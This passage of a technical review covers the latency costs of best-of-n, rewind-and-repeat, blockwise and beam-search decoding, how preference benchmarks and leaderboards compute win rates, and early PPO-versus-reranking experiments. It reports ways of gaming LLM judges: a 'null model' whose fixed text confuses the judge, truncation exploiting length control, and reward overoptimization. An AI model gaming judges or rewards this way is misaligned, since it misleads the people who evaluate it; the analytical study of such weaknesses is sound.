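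Operators usually limit the wait by capping response length. A response of natural length $X$ then takes min($X$, cap) tokens. In the lognormal example, a cap of 1,024 tokens leaves the median of best-of-16 unchanged and cuts its p99 from 2,080 tokens to 1,024. But about 28% of requests include at least one truncated response, compared with 2% when the model writes only one. The user waits for the truncated response even though it is unlikely to be selected. Without a tight cap, rare failures can cause long waits. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues set their cap at 15,000 tokens because some models fell into repetitive loops, and they flagged 956 cases in which at least one of the ten responses had apparently degenerated. At 20 milliseconds per token, a single response of 15,000 tokens would make the user wait five minutes.

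### Sampling until a response is good enough

Drawing a fixed number of responses wastes computation when the first one is already excellent. An alternative is to draw one response at a time and stop at the first whose reward reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues analyse this method under the name rewind-and-repeat. Let w be the probability that a random response reaches the threshold. The number of tries, $M$, then satisfies

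$$\Pr(M>m)=(1-w)^m,\qquad \mathbb{E}[M]=\frac{1}{w}.$$

The accepted response is a random draw from the top fraction w of the reference model's responses. Its average rank is 1 − w/2, which is also its win rate. Each acceptable response becomes 1/w times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the KL divergence is log(1/w).

With w = 0.1, the win rate is 0.95 and the average number of tries is 10. The 99th percentile is 44 tries, because 0.9⁴⁴ is the first power of 0.9 below 0.01. Best-of-19 has a win rate of up to 0.95 and needs only one parallel round.

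| | Rewind-and-repeat (w = 0.1) | Best-of-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.95 | 0.95 (bound) |
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 2.0 (bound) |
| Responses drawn | 10 on average, p99 of 44 | always 19 |
| Rounds, one after another | 10 on average, p99 of 44 | 1 |
| Average wait in the lognormal example | 3,600 tokens (72 s) | 960 tokens (19 s) |

Rewind-and-repeat draws about half as many responses as best-of-n on average, and Beirami and colleagues conclude that it raises reward more for a given amount of computation. However, it can make a user wait much longer. At the 99th percentile, it draws 44 responses. If response lengths are lognormal with a mean of 359 tokens, these total about 15,800 tokens and take more than five minutes, compared with a 99th-percentile wait of 43 seconds for best-of-19.

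The tail gets longer still if the operator uses the same reward threshold for every prompt. On a prompt where only one response in a hundred reaches the threshold, the average is 100 tries and the p99 is 459. A practical system would need to limit the number of tries and return the best response so far when it hits the limit.

Drawing several responses per round reduces the number of rounds the slowest requests need. With eight responses per round and w = 0.1, each round succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The p99 falls from 44 rounds to 6, while the average number of responses rises from 10 to 14. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) allow only two rounds in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* because they expect more rounds to take too long for an online service. They argue that doubling a request's latency to halve its computation is rarely worthwhile.

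Their method draws a first batch, notes the best reward and the time taken, and then decides whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it. If the best response so far has rank $u$ among the reference model's responses, then $N$ more responses improve the final rank by an average of

$$\int_u^1(1-t^N)\,dt=(1-u)-\frac{1-u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

Eight more responses add 29 percentage points to the expected win rate when $u$ is 0.6, but only 3 when $u$ is 0.9. The method draws the second batch only if this gain exceeds a penalty for the extra samples and waiting. If the first batch is slow, the second probably will be too, so the method accepts a lower rank. In simulations, this saved at least as much as rules with a fixed threshold, and more when latency varied a lot. The operator still has to decide how many seconds of waiting a percentage point of win rate is worth.

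### When the first text can appear

The time to the last token matters less if the user can start reading early. This example assumes a response of 500 tokens at 20 milliseconds each and ignores the time needed to process the prompt, since every method has to do this. It also assumes that all candidates have the same length, which makes best-of-n look faster than it is.

| Method | First text | Complete response |
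|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.02 s | 10 s |
| Guided decoding, token by token | 0.02 s + 1 scoring call | 10 s + 500 scoring calls |
| Blockwise selection, 32 tokens per block | 0.64 s + 1 scoring call | 10 s + 16 scoring calls |
| Best-of-n | 10 s + 1 scoring call | 10 s + 1 scoring call |

One scoring call here means one pass of the reward model or prefix scorer over all the current candidates.

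A fine-tuned model can stream from the first token because it doesn't have to choose among several responses. But if fine-tuning raised the median response length from 300 tokens to 840, the typical user would wait as long for the last token as with best-of-16, though they could read the text as it arrived.

Blockwise selection samples several 32-token continuations, keeps the best and can show it immediately, so the user sees new text about every two-thirds of a second. Mudgal and colleagues count this as one of the method's two main advantages over best-of-n, along with needing fewer samples for the same reward. They consider the wait under best-of-n intolerable for something like an essay. Smaller blocks would show the first text sooner, but they would also require more scoring calls, and each score would be based on less text. Mudgal and colleagues tried blocks of up to 32 tokens and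 expected larger ones to lose the efficiency gain over best-of-n.

Streaming also prevents the system from revising what it has shown. Blockwise selection can't replace a promising first block that leads to a poor response, whereas best-of-n scores each response as a whole. Rewind-and-repeat has to finish and score each attempt before showing any of it, so in this example the first text appears after 100 seconds on average. Beam search can safely show only the opening that all its surviving candidates share, which may not exist until late in the search.

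### Why beam search waits at every step

Beam search compares unfinished responses, so it has to bring them all to a stopping point before it can discard any. In reasoning tasks, the stopping point is usually the end of a step in the argument, and steps vary in length. If $L_{ik}$ is the number of tokens in step k of candidate i, the tokens written in sequence are

$$\sum_k \max_i L_{ik}\;\ge\;\max_i \sum_k L_{ik}.$$

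The right-hand side is the wait if the same candidates run independently, as in best-of-n. If one candidate has steps of 20 and 60 tokens and another has steps of 60 and 20, each is 80 tokens long, so best-of-2 finishes after 80. Beam search waits for the longer candidate at each step, which is 60 tokens both times, so it finishes after 120.

The gap grows with the number of candidates and steps. In an example with 16 candidates of ten steps each, step length is lognormal with a median of 30 tokens and a sigma of 0.6. If the candidates run independently, the longest takes roughly 500 tokens on average, because long and short steps within a candidate partly cancel out. If they all stop after every step, each step lasts as long as its longest candidate, and the average total rises to roughly 900 tokens. Beam search may still need fewer candidates for the same quality, so it isn't necessarily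 slower.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*, found that the processor on a consumer graphics card was busiest at the start of each step and became less busy as candidates finished and the system waited for the longest one. Under light load, no other requests were available to run on the idle part of the processor.

Fixed-length blocks largely avoid the delay caused by uneven segments, since all candidates reach the end of each block together. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *STARS* for a method that checks each block and rewrites it if the score is too low. They processed requests in a batch of 64, so one request with a long segment delayed the other 63. Ordinary sampling produced 210 tokens per second across the batch, while their method produced 185 with a check every 15 tokens and 195 with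 a check every 30. CARDS, which ends a segment where the model is uncertain about the next token, produced only 120.5, although its segments averaged a similar 18.4 tokens.

Quamar and colleagues attribute the difference to synchronization, but CARDS also discarded about three times as many tokens per rejection as the method with 15-token blocks. Throughput includes only accepted tokens, so the discarded tokens must account for some of the difference.

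### What scoring adds

Scoring a finished response is much quicker than generating it because the reward model can process all the tokens in parallel. Sixteen responses of 500 tokens each contain 8,000 tokens in total. A reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in total. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about a third of a second to score the responses, compared with 10 seconds to generate them.

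Scoring and selection take a larger share of the total time when the responses are quick to generate. In a test on one Nvidia H100 processor, *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) found that they took about 20% of the total time for best-of-32. The model did most of its reasoning in six internal steps instead of written text, so generating the responses took little time.

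Methods that score candidates during generation call the scorer many more times. If the scorer rereads each candidate from the beginning after every block of 32 tokens, it reads 32 tokens, then 64, and so on up to 512, for a total of 4,352 tokens per candidate. That is 8.5 times as many as in a single pass at the end. Storing the scorer's intermediate results avoids the rereading but takes up memory that the generating model could use. A larger scorer also adds to the wait. When Chen and colleagues paired a generator of 1.5 billion parameters with a scorer of 7 billion, scoring took nearly as long as generation once there were many candidates.

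Token-level guided decoding makes the most scorer calls, one for each token. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, the prefix scorer started as a copy of the language model, so a call should take about as long as a decoding step. Running the two in sequence would lengthen a response from 10 seconds to 20. But both need only the text so far, and the scorer rates every possible next token in one pass, so a machine with spare capacity could run them in parallel. Blockwise selection and beam search can't do this because their scorers can't start until the candidates have been generated.

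A very small scorer adds almost no delay. In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a two-layer network that reads the internal state the language model has already computed, so they don't need to run a second large model. They report a system overhead of under 1% for their search. Their scorer predicts whether a chain of reasoning will reach the correct answer. Training such a scorer requires problems with known answers, which are harder to find when the goal is a response that people prefer.

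## What preference benchmarks measure

The formulas for best-of-n assume that the same reward model picks a response and judges whether it wins. Published comparisons mostly use benchmarks instead, where a strong language model or members of the public choose between two responses. The best known are AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and LMArena. They use different judges and calculate scores differently, so an alignment method can have quite different win rates on each. None of the three scores includes a term for response time.

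### From judgments to a score

AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 fixed prompts, chosen to resemble the requests people typed into an early chatbot demonstration. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The evaluated model and GPT-4 Turbo both answer every prompt. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and it reads the two responses in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. If the judge has no preference, it gives 0.5, so a tie counts as half a win.

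Arena-Hard has harder prompts. A language model selected them from prompts that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, by checking for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the first version, in which a judge model compares responses to 500 prompts with those of an early GPT-4. The judge rates each pair twice, with the order swapped, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. One evaluation costs about $20, and the resulting rankings agreed 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's.

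On LMArena, now called simply Arena, people are the judges. A user types any prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, or declares a tie, or marks both as bad. The site then reveals the names. It has no fixed prompts and no fixed comparison model, so a raw win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, the same one that developers use to train reward models. Each model $i$ gets a strength $\beta_i$, and

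$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

*VisionArena* (2024) estimates each model's strength with a logistic regression. Each vote is one row, with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the other and 0 for all the rest. The software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them to resemble chess ratings. On this scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and 400 points means 91%.

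The Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, but over a third of Chatbot Arena's votes have been ties, so analysts either count a tie as half a win or drop it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, drops ties and keeps 137,293 decisive votes. Dropping ties exaggerates differences between models. For example, a model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 55% if ties count as half a win and 57% if they are dropped.

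Arena is still in active use. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models every few days in October 2026, with separate rankings for text, coding, search, images and other tasks. The site turns a tenth of ordinary chats into comparisons, and since May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from these. The ranking of agents, added in June, uses behaviour such as retries and user corrections as well as votes. AlpacaEval is more dated, because a leading model of 2026 would probably beat GPT-4 Turbo on nearly every prompt, leaving little room to measure an improvement. It can still distinguish between the small open models common in alignment experiments.

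### Three quantities called win rate

The reward model that selected the response, another model, or people can judge the comparisons behind a win rate. Papers call all of these results win rates, but they can differ widely for the same responses.

Win rates are most inflated when the reward model that selects the responses also judges them, because the scoring errors that get a response selected also help it win. A model fine-tuned on those scores benefits too, but best-of-n benefits most directly because it always picks the highest-scoring response, while training only shifts the model towards high scores.

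Suppose that, for a given prompt, the reward model's scores and a separate judge's scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The two agree on the better response in about three of four pairs when ρ = 0.7, and in about two of three when ρ = 0.5. The win rates of best-of-n are then roughly as follows.

| n | Judged by the selecting reward model | Separate judge, ρ = 0.7 | Separate judge, ρ = 0.5 |
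|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 71% | 65% |
| 16 | 94% | 83% | 74% |
| 64 | 98% | 90% | 81% |

This case is mild because more samples always help. With the heavy-tailed errors that Gui and colleagues studied, the separate judge's figures would eventually level off or fall.

On AlpacaEval's leaderboard of March 2024, a system called Samba-CoE-v0.2 won 21.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, and its best-of-16 version won 27.0%. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the best-of-16 version would therefore beat the ordinary one about 57% of the time. This estimate is rough and probably a little low, because averaging over easy and hard prompts shrinks the difference, but it is still far below the theoretical 94%.

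Human voters are inconsistent, and random votes pull a win rate toward 50%. If a share $r$ of votes is random, a true win rate $w$ becomes $(1-r)w+r/2$, so a true rate of 94% is measured as 85% when one vote in five is random. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that making 10% of the votes arbitrary in a public set of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes, covering 64 models, could move a model by up to five places in the ranking. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

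Inconsistent judges also make selection less useful in the first place. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive the exact effect for the simplest case, in which a judge picks the better of two responses and the same kind of judge evaluates the winner. Let $a(y)$ be the average probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to a random response from the reference model. For one prompt, the win rate is

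$$\frac{1}{2}+2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(a(y)\big).$$

For a perfectly consistent judge, $a(y)$ is the response's rank, spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a variance of 1/12. The win rate is then 2/3, which equals n/(n+1) for n = 2. If $a(y)$ is instead spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, because people often disagree about which response is better, the win rate is 52.7%.

### What length control corrects

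People and model judges both tend to prefer longer responses. This matters when comparing alignment methods because fine-tuning often makes responses longer. Asking for more detail is enough to raise a score. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary responses when Dubois and colleagues told it to be detailed, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their remedy is to estimate how the judge would have decided if both responses had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

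$$\Pr(\text{win})=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $m$ is the evaluated model and $b$ is the comparison model. The θ terms represent overall quality. The middle term contains the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each prompt, which can affect some models more than others. Removing the length term and averaging the resulting predictions over all the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

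Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 1, and one model's responses are longer by one standard deviation. The regression predicts a win rate of σ(tanh 1), or 68%, for the model with longer responses. Without the length term, it predicts 50%. With this correction, a model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models still turns 60% into 40%.

Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Open models fine-tuned on preferences fell the most in rank. One of them, which combined fine-tuning with best-of-16, fell from a 34.9% win rate to 30.0%; its responses averaged 2,616 characters, against GPT-4 Turbo's 2,049. Samba-CoE's responses were shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, so the win rate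 of its best-of-16 version rose from 27.0% to 31.5%.

Length control doesn't fully remove the effect of response length. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still rose from 18.2% to 30.3% when the instruction asked for detailed rather than concise responses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a similar result for a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whose length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% as its developers changed the requested length. Some of this variation may be justified, since a longer response can contain more useful information. The regression can't separate useful detail from padding, so it removes the entire estimated effect of length on the judge's preference.

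A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and left only the best ones intact. The regression then attributed the losses to the responses' short length and predicted that the model would do well at full length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

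A length-controlled win rate also doesn't measure efficiency, because it removes the advantage of writing longer responses but doesn't account for the time a model takes to generate them.

### Other ways to win without a better response

Formatting influences votes too. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, added response length and counts of headers, bold text and list items to the Bradley–Terry regression (LMSYS, 2024). The group reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

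Judges can also favour a response because of its position. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two responses and Arena-Hard judges each pair in both orders, so a constant preference for one side cancels out on average. When Arena started collecting votes from ordinary chats in 2026, it found that users favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a variable for each effect to its regression so that neither would count as model quality.

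Language models used as judges may favour their own writing. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same responses, always comparing them with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
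| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave itself a much higher win rate than the other two judges gave it, but it also gave every other model in the table a higher win rate than they did. All three judges ranked the models in the same order. Self-preference therefore seems to be a smaller problem for ranking quite different models than for close comparisons, such as two alignment methods applied to one model.

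*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, tested the most extreme attack, a "null model" that returned the same text for every prompt. They designed the text to confuse the judge about where the responses began and ended. The null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. No honest alignment method would produce such a text by accident, but a method that searches for high scores from a judge model can find less obvious weaknesses of the same kind, and length control doesn't protect against them.

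### Rankings that depend on the comparison model

A single score assumes that preferences are roughly transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. Under the stronger assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they prefer A to C 78% of the time.

Real preferences need not be transitive. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, the ranking depends on which one is the comparison model. Against A, C has a win rate of 70% and B has 30%. Against B, A has 70% and C has 30%. Against C, B has 70% and A has 30%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rate all three the same.

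*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, found cycles of this kind in model judges' verdicts on AlpacaEval's prompts, and found that rankings changed with the comparison model. Comparing every model with every other improved the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The small gain suggests that cycles rarely upset a ranking of very different models. Comparing two methods through their separate win rates against GPT-4 Turbo is riskier. Comparing them directly is safer because it doesn't assume transitivity.

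### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Model developers can test several unreleased versions on Arena under codenames and release the one they like best, which is best-of-n applied to models. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will overstate that version's quality by about 15 points on average. With 27 versions, the average overstatement is about 20 points.

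*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audits this practice. According to Cohere, the AI company whose researchers led the audit, it covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Cohere had its own models on the leaderboard, so it was not neutral. The audit found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. It also found that OpenAI and Google each received an estimated fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A developer with more data can train a model to suit Arena voters' tastes.

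In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the claims and argued that the selection bias soon vanishes as new votes arrive. It also emphasised that it publishes a score only for the version the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, since developers who can test dozens of versions and keep the results for unreleased ones private have a strong incentive to tune their models to the leaderboard.

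LMArena's argument addresses only part of the criticism. Votes cast after a model's release dilute a score inflated by luck, so once they make up half of the model's votes, an excess of 20 points shrinks to about 10. But they don't correct for a version that really pleases Arena's voters more without being better at anything else.

LMArena changed some of its rules. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in May, any provider may test several versions of a model, but if it tests more than ten in parallel, the released model's score is provisional until it receives 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, the site began marking the score of any model with anonymous pre-release tests as preliminary until it had enough new votes. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. Since November 2025, it has shown a range of possible ranks next to each model's position,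 because the old method showed only the most optimistic rank and so favoured new models with few votes.

### The case for win rate, and its limits

Despite these problems, Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only measure that preference data alone can justify. Such data consist of prompts, pairs of responses and labels that identify the preferred response in each pair.

- *Preference-consistency.* When there is one prompt and each model always gives the same response, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's response.
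- *Prevalence-consistency.* The measure must weight cases by how often they occur. If a model behaves like A 30% of the time and like B 70% of the time, its score must be 0.3 times A's plus 0.7 times B's. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of comparison models.

Any evaluation is a mixture of cases with one prompt and two fixed responses. Preference-consistency determines the form of the score in each case, and prevalence-consistency determines how to combine them. The only possible measure is therefore

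$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y_0\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $y$ comes from the evaluated model, $y_0$ comes from the comparison model and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. With $h(p)=p$, this is the ordinary win rate.

The proof leaves some important choices open, including the function $h$ and the comparison model. To see how $h$ matters, suppose model A's responses win with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while model B's win with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. The ordinary win rate puts A slightly ahead, by 60% to 59.5%. If $h$ is the log-odds, B is far ahead, by 1.60 to 0.41. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the average log-odds equals the average reward minus a constant, so choosing $h$ includes choosing between win rate and expected reward. Theorists disagreed about best-of-n because of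 that same choice. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the best possible model is the same for every $h$ and every comparison model, but cycles like the one above violate that assumption.

Prevalence-consistency permits only averages, so it rules out any measure of the worst 1% of responses, which someone worried about rare disasters would want. The proof also covers only preference data. Factual accuracy, cost and latency require separate data, and the proof does not show that they matter less than the win rate.

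### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict results

Some benchmarks test the reward model directly. In most of *RewardBench 2* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, the reward model must score the one good response out of four highest. This is very close to what it does in best-of-4, and the developers found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results on other tasks. The scores predicted PPO results less well. A reward model built on a different base model from the one being trained could give poor results despite a high score.

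Experiments by Zhang and Ranganath also suggest that a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee better fine-tuning. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with PPO on two preference datasets and measured win rates with a judge model that also defined the correct labels. In some runs they also used the judge as the reward, so the training signal was perfectly accurate. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one of these runs reached a win rate of only 42% over the starting model, while a run with the same penalty on divergence and a learned reward model with 81% accuracy reached 70%.

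Across all their settings, training loss predicted the win rate, but the accuracy of the reward source did not. They conclude that the difficulty of optimisation mattered more than the objective. PPO on such a small model can be unstable, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Best-of-n has no training step that could fail in this way, which is probably why accuracy predicts its results better. Gui and colleagues' simulation showed that good overall accuracy still doesn't guarantee good results with best-of-n.

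### Whether waiting time counts

The judges in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard read only text, and length control uses no timing data. A response that took ten minutes gets the same score as an identical one that took two seconds. These benchmarks therefore don't penalize best-of-64 for taking longer to show its first word than a fine-tuned model that starts streaming immediately.

Arena users may see one model finish before the other, but the instructions don't mention speed. *How It Works* tells users to choose the answer that "best fits your needs", and *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) asks which response they prefer. The published ranking method corrects for style but not for response time. Speed can still affect which comparisons take place. In February 2026, Arena was testing a button that appears while both responses are loading and replaces the models with faster ones (Arena,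 2026). A user who presses it votes on the faster pair, so an impatient user's view of a slow model may never enter the ranking.

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026), a paper on the French government's public arena, lists latency among the possible biases in the arena's votes, because faster responses might seem more fluent or reliable. The site's design happened to make this testable. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a new response or replayed a stored one. New responses appeared word by word and took a median of 4.3 seconds, while replays took a median of 0.3 seconds.

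Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that replaying a stored response all at once made it 25.8 percentage points less likely to win when the voter picked a winner (standard error 4.4 points, 1,005 votes). Across 265 texts shown both ways, the same text won 57% of such votes when users watched it appear and 29% when it arrived all at once. Voters also called the replayed text superficial or incorrect more often, although the wording was identical. The prompts were ones that many people had typed in identical form, often short questions, so the effect may differ for longer and more personal requests.

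Slow streaming had no such measurable effect. In a separate analysis of 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues used congestion at the model providers to identify responses that took longer for reasons unrelated to their content. Doubling the wait changed a response's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect. A vote also can't reflect a delay that affects both responses equally. Users asked fewer follow-up questions after a slow exchange, and developers in some coding comparisons experience each model's delay as they work, but chat leaderboards don't measure either of these.

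For best-of-n, the display effect may matter more than the wait. The chosen response is complete before the user sees any of it, so the simplest way to deliver it is all at once, as in the replays. The French data don't include responses that arrive all at once after a long wait, and the wait might change how people judge them. An operator could instead reveal the finished text gradually, but the user would then wait even longer for the last word.

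## Experiments comparing policy-gradient fine-tuning with reranking

Fine-tuning and best-of-n can use the same reward model, so researchers can compare them fairly directly. The three best-known early tests gave conflicting results on which method wins more often. Much of the later work combines the two, either by training a model to produce the outputs best-of-n would select or by preparing a model for best-of-n sampling.

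### How the training methods work

PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, repeats one cycle many times. The model writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished responses. The software then subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model. If $y_t$ is the token at position t and T is the last position, the reward at each token is

$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if } t=T\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

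If training has doubled a token's probability and β is 0.05, the penalty for that token is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The penalties over a whole response add up, on average, to β times the KL divergence.

The score arrives only at the end, so the algorithm has to estimate which tokens helped. It uses a value model, which predicts from the unfinished response how much reward is still to come, much as a prefix scorer does in guided decoding. A token's advantage is the difference between what followed and what the value model $V$ predicted:

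$$A_t=(R_t+R_{t+1}+\dots+R_T)-V(x,y_{<t}).$$

Most implementations use a less noisy version that mixes in the value model's later predictions. Those predictions are poor at first, which can destabilise training. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) describes a remedy, which is to update only the value model for the first 30 steps.

The last step changes the weights. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. PPO maximizes the average of

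$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where clip keeps the ratio between its two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. The objective stops growing once the probability passes 0.12, so this batch gives no reason to raise it further. With a negative advantage, the limit is 0.08. Clipping matters because the advantages describe the old model's responses and become less reliable as the new model moves away. After a few updates, the model writes fresh responses and the cycle starts again.

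REINFORCE-style methods drop PPO's value model and treat the whole response as a single decision. They compare its reward with a baseline, often the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, and change its probability in proportion to the difference. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which these simpler methods outperformed PPO.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also drops the value model but keeps the clipping. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Developers first used GRPO for mathematics and logic, where a response is either right or wrong. *GOPO* (2026) adapts it to preference rewards by using only the ranking of responses within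 each group. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, GOPO matched GRPO's final reward before the end of training. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the GOPO model from that point beat the final GRPO model 52% of the time, which is close to a tie.

DPO, direct preference optimization, needs no new samples during training and no separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

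$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss for each pair of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

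Training then works like ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs.

### Three early tests

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum. Their reference model was trained only to imitate human demonstrations. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and used it for both PPO and best-of-n. At 175 billion parameters, the largest size, human judges preferred best-of-64 to the reference model 68% of the time, and they preferred PPO to the reference model 58% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, best-of-64 would beat PPO in about 61% of comparisons.

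The win rate for best-of-64 can in theory reach 98%, so human judges confirmed only a modest part of the gain. If scores and human judgments were jointly normal, a 68% win rate would mean that their correlation across responses to the same prompt was only about 0.28.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why PPO did worse than best-of-n. Best-of-64 could visit different websites in each attempt and then use the reward model to pick the best of the finished answers. The reward model was trained mainly on responses from the reference model and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also needs careful tuning, while best-of-n does not. The reference model needs tuning too. Adjusting its training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they first saw between it and PPO, so a comparison with a poorly tuned reference model would have overstated PPO's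 advantage.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

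$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d(\alpha'-\beta'\log d).$$

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and β is no longer the size of a KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n's gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. Best-of-16 reaches 79% of that peak. With a reward model of this quality, decoding would become too slow for users long before overoptimization began.

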